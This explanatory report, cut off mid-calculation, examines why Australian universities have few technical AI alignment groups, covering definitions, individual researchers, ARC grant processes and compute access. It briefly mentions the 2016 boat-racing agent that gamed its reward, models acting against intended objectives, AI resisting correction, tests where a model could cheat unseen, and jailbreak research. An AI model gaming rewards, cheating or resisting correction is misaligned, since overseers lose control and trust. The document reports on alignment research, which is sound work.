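# Why Australian universities have few technical AI alignment groups

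## What a technical alignment group is, and how many Australia has

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people intend. The companies that build large AI models work on it, as do non-profits, government institutes and some universities. Australian universities do a good deal of AI research. *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2025) counted 93,302 AI-related publications from the country between 2015 and 2024. But very few Australian academics work mainly on alignment, and fewer still do so in a sizeable research group.

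There are four competing explanations for why Australian universities have few technical alignment groups. Australia may offer too little funding for alignment research. Its academics may lack computing power and access to the most capable models. The people it trains may leave. Or its institutions may have come to treat the dangers of AI as a matter of ethics, which leaves little room for other approaches. Assessing these explanations first requires a count of the groups, which depends heavily on what qualifies as one.

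### Alignment, safety and ethics

In a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, explained alignment using the example of a boat-racing game. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play the game. They wanted it to win, but they rewarded it with points, which came from hitting targets along the course and not from finishing. The system found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, on fire and crashing into other boats, and it outscored every human player without finishing the race.

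The gap between the objective people write down and the result they want is the core of the alignment problem. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute describes alignment research as the study of how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. The institute leads an international fund for this work, and the Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* divides the task into preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Some alignment questions are partly philosophical, such as whether a system should follow a person's instructions or their wishes when the two differ.

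Technical alignment research is the mathematical and experimental part of AI alignment. It includes interpretability (using a neural network's internal numbers to work out what it is computing) and oversight methods that let people check the work of AI systems that may be more capable than they are. A typical problem is how to train a robot to vacuum a room without throwing the furniture out of the window, when nobody has thought to list the furniture as something to protect. Federation University, a regional university in Victoria, gives this example in *Improving the safety of advanced AI systems* (2024), an account of work there.

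AI safety is broader than alignment. A workshop led by the philosopher Seth Lazar used a working definition of AI safety as the effort to understand and mitigate severe risks from advanced AI systems, according to MINT Lab's *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus*. This covers alignment, misuse, testing and governance. One safety question that is not mainly about alignment is what goes wrong when thousands of AI agents, each working properly for its own business, negotiate with one another. Charlton compared this problem to a traffic jam in which every driver obeys the rules.

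AI ethics covers the fairness, accountability, legality and social effects of AI, mostly of systems already in use. For example, researchers might study whether an automated system that assesses welfare claims treats similar claimants alike, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

These boundaries are not sharp. Peter Vamplew, who leads the Federation University work, includes fairness, bias and transparency among his concerns and thinks that they and safety belong together. Searching for the word "align" would also find too many Australian alignment groups. Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* uses the word for bringing AI into line with societal values, by which the university means fairness, transparency and privacy. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, uses a stricter definition that is useful here. It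 covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, and excludes misuse, policy and general tests of what models can do.

### What makes a group, and who pays for it

A dedicated group, for the purpose of counting, has four things:

- a continuing academic leader
- several researchers or doctoral students
- money that lasts beyond one grant
- alignment as its main subject

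The conditions are a judgement call, but each has a reason. A doctorate takes three years or more, so students need a supervisor who will stay until they finish. A lone professor with a side interest trains few people. Groups that rely on a single grant tend to dissolve when it ends. A team that spends only a tenth of its time on alignment will hire people for its other work.

A university can come close to meeting the test. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* describes a research group in Germany that works on the alignment of autonomous language-model agents, on evaluation and on how models generalise from their training data. The University of Bonn has the mAI alignment lab, a junior research group under Florian Mai with projects on oversight and on misalignment that emerges from training. Junior groups in Germany usually run for a fixed term, so Bonn's might not meet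 the requirement for lasting funding, but a student who wants to do a doctorate on alignment can find it by name and apply.

Australian groups draw on several sources of money. The university pays its continuing academics to teach and do research. Nearly everyone else depends on money that the group's leader has to win, and the largest public source outside medicine is the Australian Research Council (ARC), which awards grants by competition. Monash University's *Monash leads Australia with over $49m in ARC Discovery Project grants* reports 72 funded projects in one round, with "safer AI" among their topics. That averages roughly $680,000 a project, enough for perhaps one or two junior researchers over a few years. The ARC also runs fellowships for individual academics early in their careers. Doctoral students live on scholarships from the university or from a research centre with its own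 funds. Philanthropy fills some of the gaps. Founders Pledge, a charitable initiative based in the United Kingdom, gave the Federation University team $127,000 to employ one research assistant. By comparison, the Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per project, and sometimes more. To last, a group needs overlapping funding from several of these sources, because junior researchers cannot wait a year for the next grant.

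### University by university

The nearest thing to a dedicated group is at Federation University, which is not one of the large research universities. Vamplew and Cameron Foale work there on multi-objective reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a single number, the reward. Their agents receive several rewards and have to find an acceptable trade-off between them. The vacuuming robot would get one reward for a clean floor and another for leaving the room as it was. It could move a chair to clean under it, but it would do better if it put the chair back. Vamplew calls this a low-impact agent. The reasoning is that an agent that changes less is likely to do less harm by accident.

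Vamplew has worked on safety since 2018. In 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning gave a paper he wrote with Swiss and American co-authors "spotlight" status, reserved for the top 3.5 per cent of submissions. The paper is about keeping advanced AI from reducing human agency. He and Foale belong to the Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Collective, which has academics and students from Federation, Deakin and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Richard Dazeley co-leads the collective. Deakin University's page *Professor Richard Dazeley* describes him as a founding researcher of the multi-objective method, which he applies to what he calls the human-alignment problem. He also heads a laboratory and a research programme on explainable, human-aligned systems.

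So the collective has continuing leaders, an alignment agenda and, across three universities, probably enough people. Its weak point is funding, since the Founders Pledge grant covers one post and the team planned to start with "very small problems". There is also some doubt about how much it focuses on alignment, because Dazeley's listed fields range from computer vision to social robotics and he is deputy head of his school.

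The well-known name at the Australian National University (ANU) is Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would act optimally in an unknown environment if it had unlimited computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, but mathematicians can prove results about it, some of which bear on how a very capable agent would behave. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* lists him as a researcher at Google DeepMind and a professor at ANU. Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Marcus Hutter* calls the professorship honorary, which would normally mean no salary and little duty to supervise. He is also research director of AIXI Labs, a London non-profit with a core team of three that tries to extend results about AIXI to agents built on language models. His research fits technical alignment, but it is hard to count him as the continuing leader of a group in Canberra. ANU also hosts the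 MINT Lab, which studies AI as part of a larger system of people and institutions. This is AI safety research and overlaps with technical work, but technical alignment is not the lab's main subject.

Until recently, Melbourne had a leader in Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who moved into singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. Many different settings of a neural network's parameters can produce the same behaviour, and the geometry of those equivalent settings affects what the network learns. The theory summarises that geometry with a number λ, the learning coefficient. In a textbook model, where each parameter has a distinct effect, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it is usually far smaller. With n training examples, the expected excess error of the model's Bayesian prediction is about λ/n. Estimates of λ shift during training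 as the network acquires new internal structure, so alignment researchers can use them to look for such changes without knowing beforehand what form they will take.

Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety non-profit, according to *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, a page on the site of MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. His research has continued, and ML Anthology's *Murfet, Daniel* lists papers from 2025 and 2026 on the interpretability of language models, at least three of them written with Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus. The University of Melbourne has described an AI Assurance Lab whose work is related to alignment. The lab tests whether attackers can fool a machine learning system, contaminate its training data or extract private information from it. It is uncertain whether the lab is still active in 2026.

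Susan Wei, an associate professor of statistics at Monash since December 2024, co-wrote one of those 2025 papers, on how transformers develop in stages during training. She works on singular learning theory and Bayesian deep learning, and once held an ARC early-career fellowship. She describes her field as statistics and deep learning, without mentioning alignment. Having a continuing academic whose tools alignment researchers use is valuable, but she is one person rather than a group.

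A 2025 event in Sydney showed how much interest there is in AI safety, but there was no permanent team to continue the work after the last talk on 12 December. Murfet, Wei and Geordie Williamson ran the six-week event, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, in November and December. (The programme still listed Murfet under Melbourne, so he may keep an honorary link there.) Hutter lectured on AIXI, Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke on interpretability, and Vanessa Kosoy gave a series on the theory of agents. The organisers believed that many mathematicians want to contribute but have no clear way to start.

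Adelaide University runs its Responsible AI Research Centre with CSIRO, the national science agency, and with funding from the South Australian government. The centre has named leaders for each of its four themes: misinformation, AI that acts safely in physical surroundings, evaluation, and causal reasoning. The evaluation theme comes closest to alignment, because its goal is to build systems that recognise when they know too little and ask for help. The centre has leaders, staff and institutional money, but it isn't an alignment group because its subject is trustworthy AI in general.

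The *Cross Lab Responsible AI Research Group* at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) resembles it on a smaller scale. The group proposes standards for responsible AI and works on robustness and security. The only lead for the University of Queensland is weak. Academic Jobs, a recruitment site, describes surveys of public attitudes to AI risk by the psychologists Michael Noetel and Alexander Saeri, who study the risks and the public's view of them rather than how AI systems work internally.

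| University | Who, and on what | Named people on technical alignment | Parts of the test met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation University | Vamplew and Foale: multi-objective methods, low-impact agents | 2, and money for one assistant | Leader and subject; enough people only together with Deakin and UNSW |
| Deakin University | Dazeley: the same methods, explainable agents | 1 | Leader; subject in part |
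| UNSW | Members of the collective, unnamed | Unknown | Unknown |
| ANU | Hutter: theory of AIXI. MINT Lab: social and institutional side of AI safety | 1 | Subject (Hutter), with the post as leader in doubt |
| Monash | Wei: singular learning theory | 1 | Leader; subject in part |
| Melbourne | AI Assurance Lab: attacks on machine learning systems | None confirmed since Murfet left | None for alignment |
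| Sydney | Six-week programme in 2025 | No standing team | None |
| Adelaide University | Responsible AI Research Centre: four themes | None confirmed | Leader, people and probably money; not the subject |
| Queensland | Noetel and Saeri: surveys, mapping of risks | Unknown | Unknown |
| UTS | Responsible AI group: standards, robustness, security | None confirmed | Leader; not the subject |

These numbers are minimums. Universities seldom list doctoral students by topic, and the entries for UNSW and Queensland each rest on a single mention, so they are better read as missing data than as zeros. Australia also has about thirty other universities.

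The speaker list for the first Australian AI Safety Forum, held in Sydney in November 2024, offers a rough cross-check. *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (Nickels, 2024) gives the affiliations of seven speakers. Three were from ANU, and none were from other Australian universities. Of those three, only Hutter does mathematical work on alignment. Organisers choose speakers for many reasons, including fame and travel costs, but if a sizeable technical group had existed that year, it would probably have been on the programme.

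### How far the count depends on the definition

Australia has no confirmed dedicated group under the full test. If the test did not require lasting funding, Australia would have one, the collective at Federation, Deakin and UNSW.

If we count individuals instead of groups, Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley, Hutter and Wei make five named academics at four universities. That total is generous, since Hutter's main job appears to be at DeepMind and Wei does not describe herself as an alignment researcher. Including doctoral students would raise it, perhaps by a lot, but most of them would be students of these same five people.

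A definition that covered all of AI safety would also include the MINT Lab and the survey researchers in Queensland. Adding robustness, security and responsible AI would bring in Adelaide, UTS and Melbourne's assurance lab. Nine of the ten universities in the table would then have some work that counts, and a search for "trustworthy machine learning" would surely find more.

Technical alignment research is scarce in Australian universities by every count limited to alignment, even one that includes academics working alone. The broadest count also includes research on making AI robust, fair and accountable, which Australian universities do plenty of. The case for a gap therefore depends on the view that this broader research will not keep much more capable systems under control. The Alignment Project says today's methods for training and controlling AI are likely insufficient for future systems,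 and points to small experiments in which models already act against their intended objectives.

Australia's count may also not be unusually low, because dedicated alignment groups are rare everywhere. Bratanova and colleagues put Australia's share of the world's AI publications at 1.9 per cent in 2024. If the world had fifty dedicated university groups, a number chosen only for illustration, and they followed publication share, Australia would expect about one and would have a nearly four in ten chance of having none. A count of zero or one therefore cannot by itself establish that anything in Australia holds the subject back. More of the evidence has to come from the individual histories behind the count and from comparison with similar countries.

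Some Australian alignment research takes place outside the universities. CSIRO leads an alignment project with support from the government's new Australian AI Safety Institute. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, employs a safety researcher whom Timaeus helps to fund, according to the institute's page *Liam Carroll*.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

If research funding is the obstacle, grant records should show rejected alignment proposals, or academics who continued alignment work on small outside grants, as the Federation University team did. The records should also show funding for related subjects of similar cost, because a general shortage would reduce all AI research, not alignment in particular. An absence of alignment grants is weak evidence of a funding obstacle if hardly anyone applied.

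If limited computing power and model access explain why Australia has few groups, Australian work should lean towards theory and small systems. Experiments on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, need many specialised chips or a developer's cooperation, while proofs need neither. Judging by the table, Australian work does lean that way, with research on AIXI, singular learning theory and toy problems in reinforcement learning. But the pattern would look the same if a few mathematicians simply happened to live in Australia. Stronger evidence would be researchers who tried to run large experiments and could not, or who moved somewhere that let them. Alignment groups at universities abroad with no better access would be evidence against the explanation.

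Departures can be dated, so it is possible to test whether they explain the shortage. If they do, there should be enough people who trained or taught in Australia and now do alignment research elsewhere to have staffed a group or two. A university's alignment activity should also drop when its leader leaves, and not recover. Melbourne seems to fit this pattern. It is harder to explain why nobody replaced the leader who left, since universities lose professors all the time and replace them in subjects they want to keep.

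If Australia has few alignment groups because AI ethics dominates, then strategies, funding calls and the founding papers of research centres should describe the dangers of AI mainly as bias, opacity and unaccountable decisions. Posts and money should have gone to work on those problems. Adelaide's centre, which meets every criterion on the list except subject, fits this explanation. But ethics must also have displaced alignment, not merely grown alongside it. In that case, some researchers should have reworded alignment proposals to win support, or had them rejected because reviewers did not recognise the problem. Countries with an equally strong ethics tradition should also have few alignment groups, and if they have many, that would count against the explanation.

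Several of these explanations can be true together, and one problem can cause another. A professor who cannot fund students has a reason to leave, and then nobody is left to apply for the next grant. The records would then show a departure and no grant applications, even though the original cause was a lack of funding.

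## Grant records: what the Australian Research Council has funded

The ARC's grant records are the obvious place to check whether Australia has few technical alignment groups because nobody funds them. ARC grants make up more than a third of the competitive research income that universities receive from the federal government, according to the Australian Research Council's *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (2026). Between 2004 and 2024, the ARC awarded $14.8 billion to more than 29,000 projects, out of over 126,000 applications.

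### How the ARC chooses projects

An academic who wanted money for an alignment project would normally apply to Discovery Projects, which funds research that applicants propose. Grants range from $30,000 to $500,000 a year for up to five years, according to guidance from Macquarie University. The ARC also pays the salaries of individual researchers, through the Discovery Early Career Researcher Award for those who finished their doctorates fairly recently and Future Fellowships for those in mid-career. Linkage Projects fund research with a partner outside the university, such as a company. Centres of Excellence fund large teams across several universities.

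Under the guidelines that the Australian Research Council (2024) issued for Discovery Projects, the university submits the application and names the researchers on it. Two documents explain what happens next, the Australian Research Council's *Review of the Discovery Projects 2-step application process* (2026) and the Australian Research Council's *General Assessor Handbook* (2026). For projects due to start in 2027 the steps are:

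1. The applicants write a two-page expression of interest, without a budget. Three members of the ARC's College of Experts, a pool of mostly senior academics, score it, and the ARC invites the best applicants to apply in full.
2. The ARC assigns each full application to General Assessors. It matches them partly by field of research codes, the official subject labels, of which each assessor lists six to ten. The lead assessor usually works close to the subject, and the others have supplementary expertise.
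3. The lead assessor picks Detailed Assessors, who write comments. The applicants see the comments, without names or scores, and can reply.
4. The General Assessors settle their scores, and a committee of them discusses the ranked list.
5. The ARC's board makes the final decision.

Assessors judge the researchers as well as the idea. They are supposed to weigh a track record against the researcher's opportunities, so a young researcher doesn't have to match a professor's list of papers. They may count preprints, which helps a fast-moving subject, but only those in a recognised archive. Some alignment research first appears in web forum posts, which would probably not qualify.

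Each application also includes a statement of how the research serves the national interest. Alignment researchers should find this easy to write now that the government has its own AI safety institute. Applicants can also link a project to official research priorities, but this can't be essential, because the ARC's data list no priority for several Future Fellowships that start in 2026.

### Where a new subject loses ground

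A field with few senior academics is at the greatest disadvantage at the expression of interest stage. The Australian Research Council concedes that specialists may not have reviewed applications in emerging sub-fields, because only College members read applications at this stage. An assessor who works on databases would have two pages to learn why an AI system might resist correction and how mathematics could address the problem.

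Applications that get past this point need Detailed Assessors, and the lead assessor has to know whom to ask. Australia has five named academics in technical alignment by a generous count, and three of them belong to the same collective, so those three could hardly assess one another. An overseas specialist could assess the application, if the lead assessor knew the subject well enough to find one.

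Track record also matters, whatever allowance assessors make for age. In the 2024 Discovery Projects round, researchers with 16 or more years' experience succeeded 17.7 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for those with six to 15 years. The rate was 12.1 per cent among the few applicants with five years or less, and it fell to 2.7 per cent in the following round. The Australian Research Council (ARC) explains that it intends Discovery Projects for established researchers. But its early-career scheme is no easier to win. For awards starting in 2026, 200 of 1,532 applications succeeded, or 13.1 per cent, according to the ARC's *Selection Report*.

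In 2024, teams that included a member of the ARC College of Experts had a success rate of 26.9 per cent, compared with 15.1 per cent for other teams. The ARC attributes the difference to the eminence of College members. If that is right, assessors aren't favouring their colleagues, but a young field is still at a disadvantage because it has few eminent researchers to include on a team.

In 2024 the Group of Eight, Australia's large research universities, had a success rate of 16.3 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for all other institutions. The gap widened to about three percentage points in the next round, entirely at the expression of interest stage. An alignment proposal from Federation University would therefore probably not fail because of the university's standing, at least at the full application stage.

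According to Macquarie, Discovery Projects that start in 2028 will no longer have the two-page expression of interest that filters applications. Applicants will also lose the right of reply, so they won't be able to correct an assessor who has misread an unfamiliar proposal.

From 2027 the ARC will also begin to replace its 15 schemes with the seven listed in its *New NCGP Schemes*. The first to open, Explore, is for high-risk research and looks like a good fit for a speculative alignment project. But the ARC will stop paying the salaries of mid-career and senior researchers, so a university would have to pay the salary of an Australian who came home after ten years of alignment work at a company abroad. Previously, that researcher could have hoped for a Future Fellowship.

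None of these obstacles is peculiar to alignment. Quantum computing was a new subject once, and it got through.

### AI and quantum physics

Between 2010 and 2023 the ARC awarded $240 million to research under AI codes and $226 million to research under quantum physics codes, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025). Most of the AI money went to individual discovery grants, whereas quantum physics had a succession of Centres of Excellence. The Academy calls the AI projects "ad hoc and atomised".

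The $240 million is only a rough measure of AI research, because many projects that use AI are classified under other fields. Bratanova and colleagues place 18 per cent of Australia's AI publications in computer science. One Future Fellowship that starts in 2026 will use AI image recognition to measure how much junk food advertising children see online, and the ARC files it under marketing. The Academy also lists code 4601 as artificial intelligence, but in the 2020 national classification 4601 is applied computing and artificial intelligence is 4602. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the total covers a somewhat different set of grants.

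Taken at face value, $240 million over 14 years is about $17 million a year for all AI research. At the 2024 average of $720,000 per ARC project, that would fund about 24 projects a year, on everything from robotics to translation.

The type of grant matters because a dedicated group has to outlast its grants. A Centre of Excellence gets $1 million to $5 million a year for up to seven years, which is long enough to train two generations of doctoral students. It can keep a promising postdoc (a researcher on a short contract after the doctorate) whose first project failed. It also pays its students $41,555 a year, compared with $34,338 on a Discovery Project. When it closes, its members have spent years working together, which must help when they apply for the next one.

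The Australian Research Council (ARC) considered 85 expressions of interest for centres starting in 2026 and funded eight, at about $35 million each. None has AI in its title. Two concern quantum technology, one at the University of New South Wales on the performance of quantum computers and one at Sydney on the mathematics of security in the quantum era. Together, these two awards are worth 29 per cent of what the ARC spent under AI codes in 14 years.

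It isn't clear that the ARC turned down an AI centre. Of the 18 proposals that reached the final stage, only one had information and computing sciences as its field, and the ARC funded it. The ARC rejected most proposals earlier. The engineering and computing panel shortlisted two of its 21 expressions of interest, while the panel for mathematics and the physical sciences shortlisted eight of 21. An AI proposal may have been among the 19 that the engineering and computing panel rejected, but the ARC's selection report does not name them.

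Cause and effect could also run the other way. Quantum physicists may have won centres because they already had big groups that could agree on a programme. The final-stage proposals named an average of about 22 lead researchers each. Five alignment academics, one of them apparently employed elsewhere, could not have put together a bid like that. So the lack of centres better explains why Australian AI research is scattered than why so little of it is on alignment. A large machine learning centre could still have given an alignment team somewhere to start.

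The ARC has funded one large centre on a subject close to AI, the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). Its $33.4 million grant, which the Academy leaves out of the $240 million, equals about two years of ARC spending under AI codes. The ARC has therefore given large, long-term funding to research on the social side of AI, though this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to alignment.

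Machine learning used to have a more permanent base at National ICT Australia (NICTA), an information technology research organisation that operated from 2002 until 2016, when it merged with CSIRO and became Data61. Machine learning was one of its five branches. The merger can't have closed down much alignment research, because hardly any university in the world had an alignment group in 2016, and Vamplew began his safety work two years later. At most, Australia lost a place where a team might later have grown, and even that is uncertain, since Data61 carried on inside CSIRO.

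### What a small group costs

The Australian Research Council's *2026 ARC Salary and Stipend Rates* (2025) can be used to estimate the cost of a group of the size required by the definition of a dedicated group. The postdoc rate below is the ARC's rate for teams under its senior fellowships, and it includes 30 per cent on top of salary for costs such as superannuation.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
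| Two postdocs at $126,886 | $253,772 |
| Three doctoral stipends at $34,338 | $103,014 |
| Group without its leader's salary | $356,786 |
| Leader, at the lowest Future Fellowship rate | $196,328 |
| Group with its leader's salary | $553,114 |

This leaves out travel, equipment and computing. It also understates wages, because universities often pay more than the ARC's rates and have to make up the difference. At the top step in ANU's *ARC Salary Schedule* (2026), the gap for an early-career fellow is $12,307 a year.

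The Australian Research Council's *Over $370 million invested in fundamental research to advance Australia's knowledge* reports just over 520 Discovery Projects awards in the 2026 round, averaging about $710,000 each. That average would support the group, without its leader, for two years, but a doctorate takes at least three. One postdoc and two students, who would barely make a group, could be supported for a little over three and a half years.

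To fund the larger team with Discovery Projects alone, the leader would need a new one every two years. The rules now prevent this. According to Macquarie, nobody who wins a project starting in 2026 or 2027 may apply for one starting in 2028. A group therefore needs at least two academics who can win grants, or a second kind of funding.

Most applications fail. The Academy gives a success rate of 16 per cent for AI-coded projects in 2024, about the same as for Discovery Projects overall. That year the ARC funded 421 of 2,590 Discovery Projects applications, or 16.3 per cent. The rate was 16.2 per cent in engineering and computing, and 17.0 per cent in mathematics and the physical sciences. The Academy's figure could refer to dollars, because the Academy introduces it by comparing the sums applicants requested with the sums they received. But its phrase "the success rate of these projects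 being funded" suggests that it counts projects, as does the similar ARC rate.

An alignment researcher who applies once a year for three years, with a 16 per cent chance each time, has a 41 per cent chance of at least one award (1 − 0.84³). This assumes that the attempts are independent and that everybody has the same odds. In reality, the same person returns to much the same panel with much the same track record, and the odds differ between teams. At the 2026 round's rates, a team with a College member (27.0 per cent) would have a 61 per cent chance over three years, compared with 32 per cent for a team without one (12.1 per cent). Someone trying to start an alignment group in Australia would most likely be on a team without a College member.

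A competent alignment researcher could quite possibly apply for three years and get nothing, but so could a competent chemist. General scarcity can explain why any given group is small or short-lived, but not why Australia has so many groups in computer vision, say, and so few in alignment. The ARC's total AI funding is also large enough to support an alignment group. One that costs $357,000 a year would take about 2 per cent of the ARC's average spending on AI.

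### Awards close to alignment

The Australian Research Council publishes data on 34,963 grants. Each entry has a title, a summary, an amount and a main field, such as sociology or cybersecurity. The fields are broad, so anyone looking for alignment grants has to search the titles and summaries for keywords, then read many entries to check the results, because the keywords can mislead. "Alignment" can also refer to DNA sequences or lenses. "Interpretability" may mean making a diagnostic tool's output clear to a doctor. "AI safety" could refer to driverless mining trucks. A proposal on value learning (how a system could work out what people want from their behaviour) might use the term "preference inference" and none of the usual keywords.

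Individual awards give a better idea of what the ARC funds close to alignment. Two of the Monash University projects have relevant titles. "Can Machines Unlearn? Toward Next-Generation Safe Artificial Intelligence" is presumably about removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model, and the other is on formal explanations of AI decisions. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Among Recent Discovery Grant Winners* (October 2025) listed another explanation project, led by the philosopher Samuel Baron at Melbourne. Baron's team wants an alternative to the popular method of explaining a decision by how different inputs would have changed it. Members of the ADM+S Centre have new Discovery Projects on commonsense reasoning and on reducing hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up.

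The project closest to alignment is probably a University of Sydney study of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful answers despite its training. *Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, an entry on CivicGraph, a site that republishes grant records, gives the project's value as up to $725,800. Jailbreaks are relevant to alignment because a model that gives harmful answers when a request is cleverly phrased has not reliably learned what its developers intended. But the project's stated aim is security against people who attack the model, which usually comes under misuse rather than alignment.

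The ARC has also funded research on how AI affects society. GrantConnect, the federal register of grants, lists $496,042 for the Linkage Project *Socially Responsible Insurance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A $1,151,793 Future Fellowship will fund a study of how Australians use AI for spiritual guidance. The ARC's assessors are evidently open to unusual questions about AI.

These grants are only examples, so they can't show what share of ARC money goes to alignment, or that the share is zero. The share for AI ethics is also hard to work out, because the spirituality project is classified under religious studies and others will be under law or philosophy. This kind of search can also miss useful awards, perhaps including Susan Wei's early-career fellowship.

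### Rejected, or never written

A more basic limit is that published awards include only successful proposals. If the ARC has never funded an alignment group, its assessors may have rejected several good proposals, or nobody may have submitted one.

Whether a lack of grants suggests prejudice against alignment research depends on how many proposals academics have submitted. If alignment proposals succeed as often as others, 16 per cent of the time, the chance that five would all fail is 42 per cent. It would take 18 proposals to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Given how few Australian academics work on alignment, five proposals seems more likely than 18.

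Low success rates may also discourage people before they apply. In its 2026 policy review, the Australian Research Council says that its projects have become much alike in scale, and that strong competition may have narrowed universities' ideas of what is likely to win. That comment is about the size of projects, but applicants could be cautious about subjects too. A lecturer making one application this year, whose promotion may depend on it, has good reason to propose something the panel already knows. An alignment researcher might do this by calling the project "trustworthy" or "robust" AI, in which case the award list would include alignment research under another name.

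The ARC could settle much of this by counting the failed proposals that deal with alignment, without naming anybody. It holds the text of failed applications and has already released enough about them for the Academy to compare the money requested with the money awarded. Applicants could also help by sharing the comments they receive from Detailed Assessors. A few comments in which assessors called alignment science fiction, or asked why the proposal didn't discuss fairness, would be much better evidence of a barrier than the absence of awards.

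### Money from outside the ARC

Universities can also fund research themselves. ANU committed more than $1.5 million a year of its own money, for at least three years, to Humanising Machine Intelligence, a project to design AI that represents "Australian values". Seth Lazar led the team, which included social scientists and computer scientists. The same money would have paid for four groups of the size priced above, not counting their leaders. This suggests that funding isn't the whole problem, because ANU could afford a substantial programme on AI and values but chose one that was mostly not technical alignment, though the two overlap.

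Philanthropic grants for alignment at Australian universities are harder to trace than ARC grants because donors don't have to announce them. The one clear case is the $127,000 that Founders Pledge gave the Federation University team for a research assistant, which is almost exactly what the ARC allows for one postdoc for one year. This case fits the funding explanation well, since two established academics continued their alignment research on a small sum from abroad. But it is only one case, and the grant is too small and brief to make a group permanent. Larger sums specifically for alignment have only recently become available, through the international Alignment Project, which Australia joined as a backer in February 2026.

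## Infrastructure and access records: compute and frontier models

Many alignment researchers need an AI model to experiment on and chips to run it. A shortage of either could stop a group from forming even where a grant covered salaries. How much a group needs depends on the type of research it does.

### What alignment researchers need

A language model consists largely of its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets customers send prompts over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the model, examine its internal computations and change it.

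Interpretability researchers need a model's parameters. In a typical experiment, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one fact, copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, that part of the network probably carries the fact. Researchers can't do this by sending prompts to a closed model. Singular learning theorists also need the parameters, and to track the learning coefficient λ during training, they need copies of the model that the developer saved along the way.

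Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A researcher might fine-tune a model to write insecure code and then test whether it also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning usually takes more chips than interpretability, because training on a passage takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models remotely but don't show them the resulting parameters.

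Behavioural testing takes the least equipment. The researcher puts a model in a situation, such as one where it could cheat without being caught, and records what it does. A laptop and a paid account are enough, but the results describe only the model tested, so studying how the newest closed models behave requires access to them. Theorists such as Hutter can mostly work without models or chips.

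### The chips Australian academics can use

Australia has two national research supercomputers, Gadi at the National Computational Infrastructure (NCI) in Canberra and Setonix at the Pawsey centre in Perth. Gadi has 776 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to ANU, which houses it. Most are probably old, since Sydney Informatics Hub's *About NCI Gadi*, an early training guide, lists 640 Nvidia V100s, a model from 2017. For Setonix, UNSW's *GADI & Pawsey* lists 192 GPU nodes (separate computers) with eight AMD chips in each. That probably counts every card twice, because the plan was for a little over 750 cards, and four per node would make 768. If so, the two machines have about 1,500 GPUs between them.

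They share these chips with climate scientists, chemists and astronomers. The main way to get time on them is a yearly national competition, which judges projects on scientific excellence, national impact and technical readiness. The 2026 round drew 245 applications for 2.2 billion hours of computing, nearly three times what was available, according to Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. In a separate scheme for Pawsey's partner institutions, applicants requested 1.4 times the available GPU time.

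Academics can avoid the competition by using time that their own university has bought. The University of Sydney's *Sydney HPC Scheme* offers each lead researcher up to 300,000 "service units" a quarter, free and without merit assessment. Students can use the time, but a member of the research staff has to lead the project. Monash University's *Open Call for Monash NCI Scheme 2025 Q2* (2025) describes a scheme that was only lightly competitive, with a limit of 600,000 units on Gadi. Pawsey also runs a faster route with a fixed quarterly share for each institution.

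Some universities have bought newer chips of their own. The University of Sydney's *GPU Cluster* describes a machine with 24 Nvidia H200s, which researchers can already use to run and fine-tune models. W.Media's *La Trobe University* reports that La Trobe has ordered the same number, but for a centre that works on cancer vaccines and other medical technology. Monash is spending $60 million on an AI supercomputer, and Information Age reported that the core hardware would come online in early 2026. An alignment researcher at Sydney or Monash is therefore probably better placed to get compute than one at Federation University, which doesn't advertise a cluster.

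The federal government is expanding national computing capacity. The Australian Government Department of Education lists a $32,159,441 grant to NCI for a national AI computing capability, which Pawsey and the Australian Research Data Commons will help develop. Scientists have asked for far more. InnovationAus' *Scientists push government for $2bn supercomputing plan* quotes a budget submission that describes the existing machines as oversubscribed and near the end of their lives.

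### What a study would cost

Suppose a doctoral student wants to run the insecure-code experiment. She takes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and trains 50 copies, varying the examples and the random settings. Each copy sees 10 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so each copy needs

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

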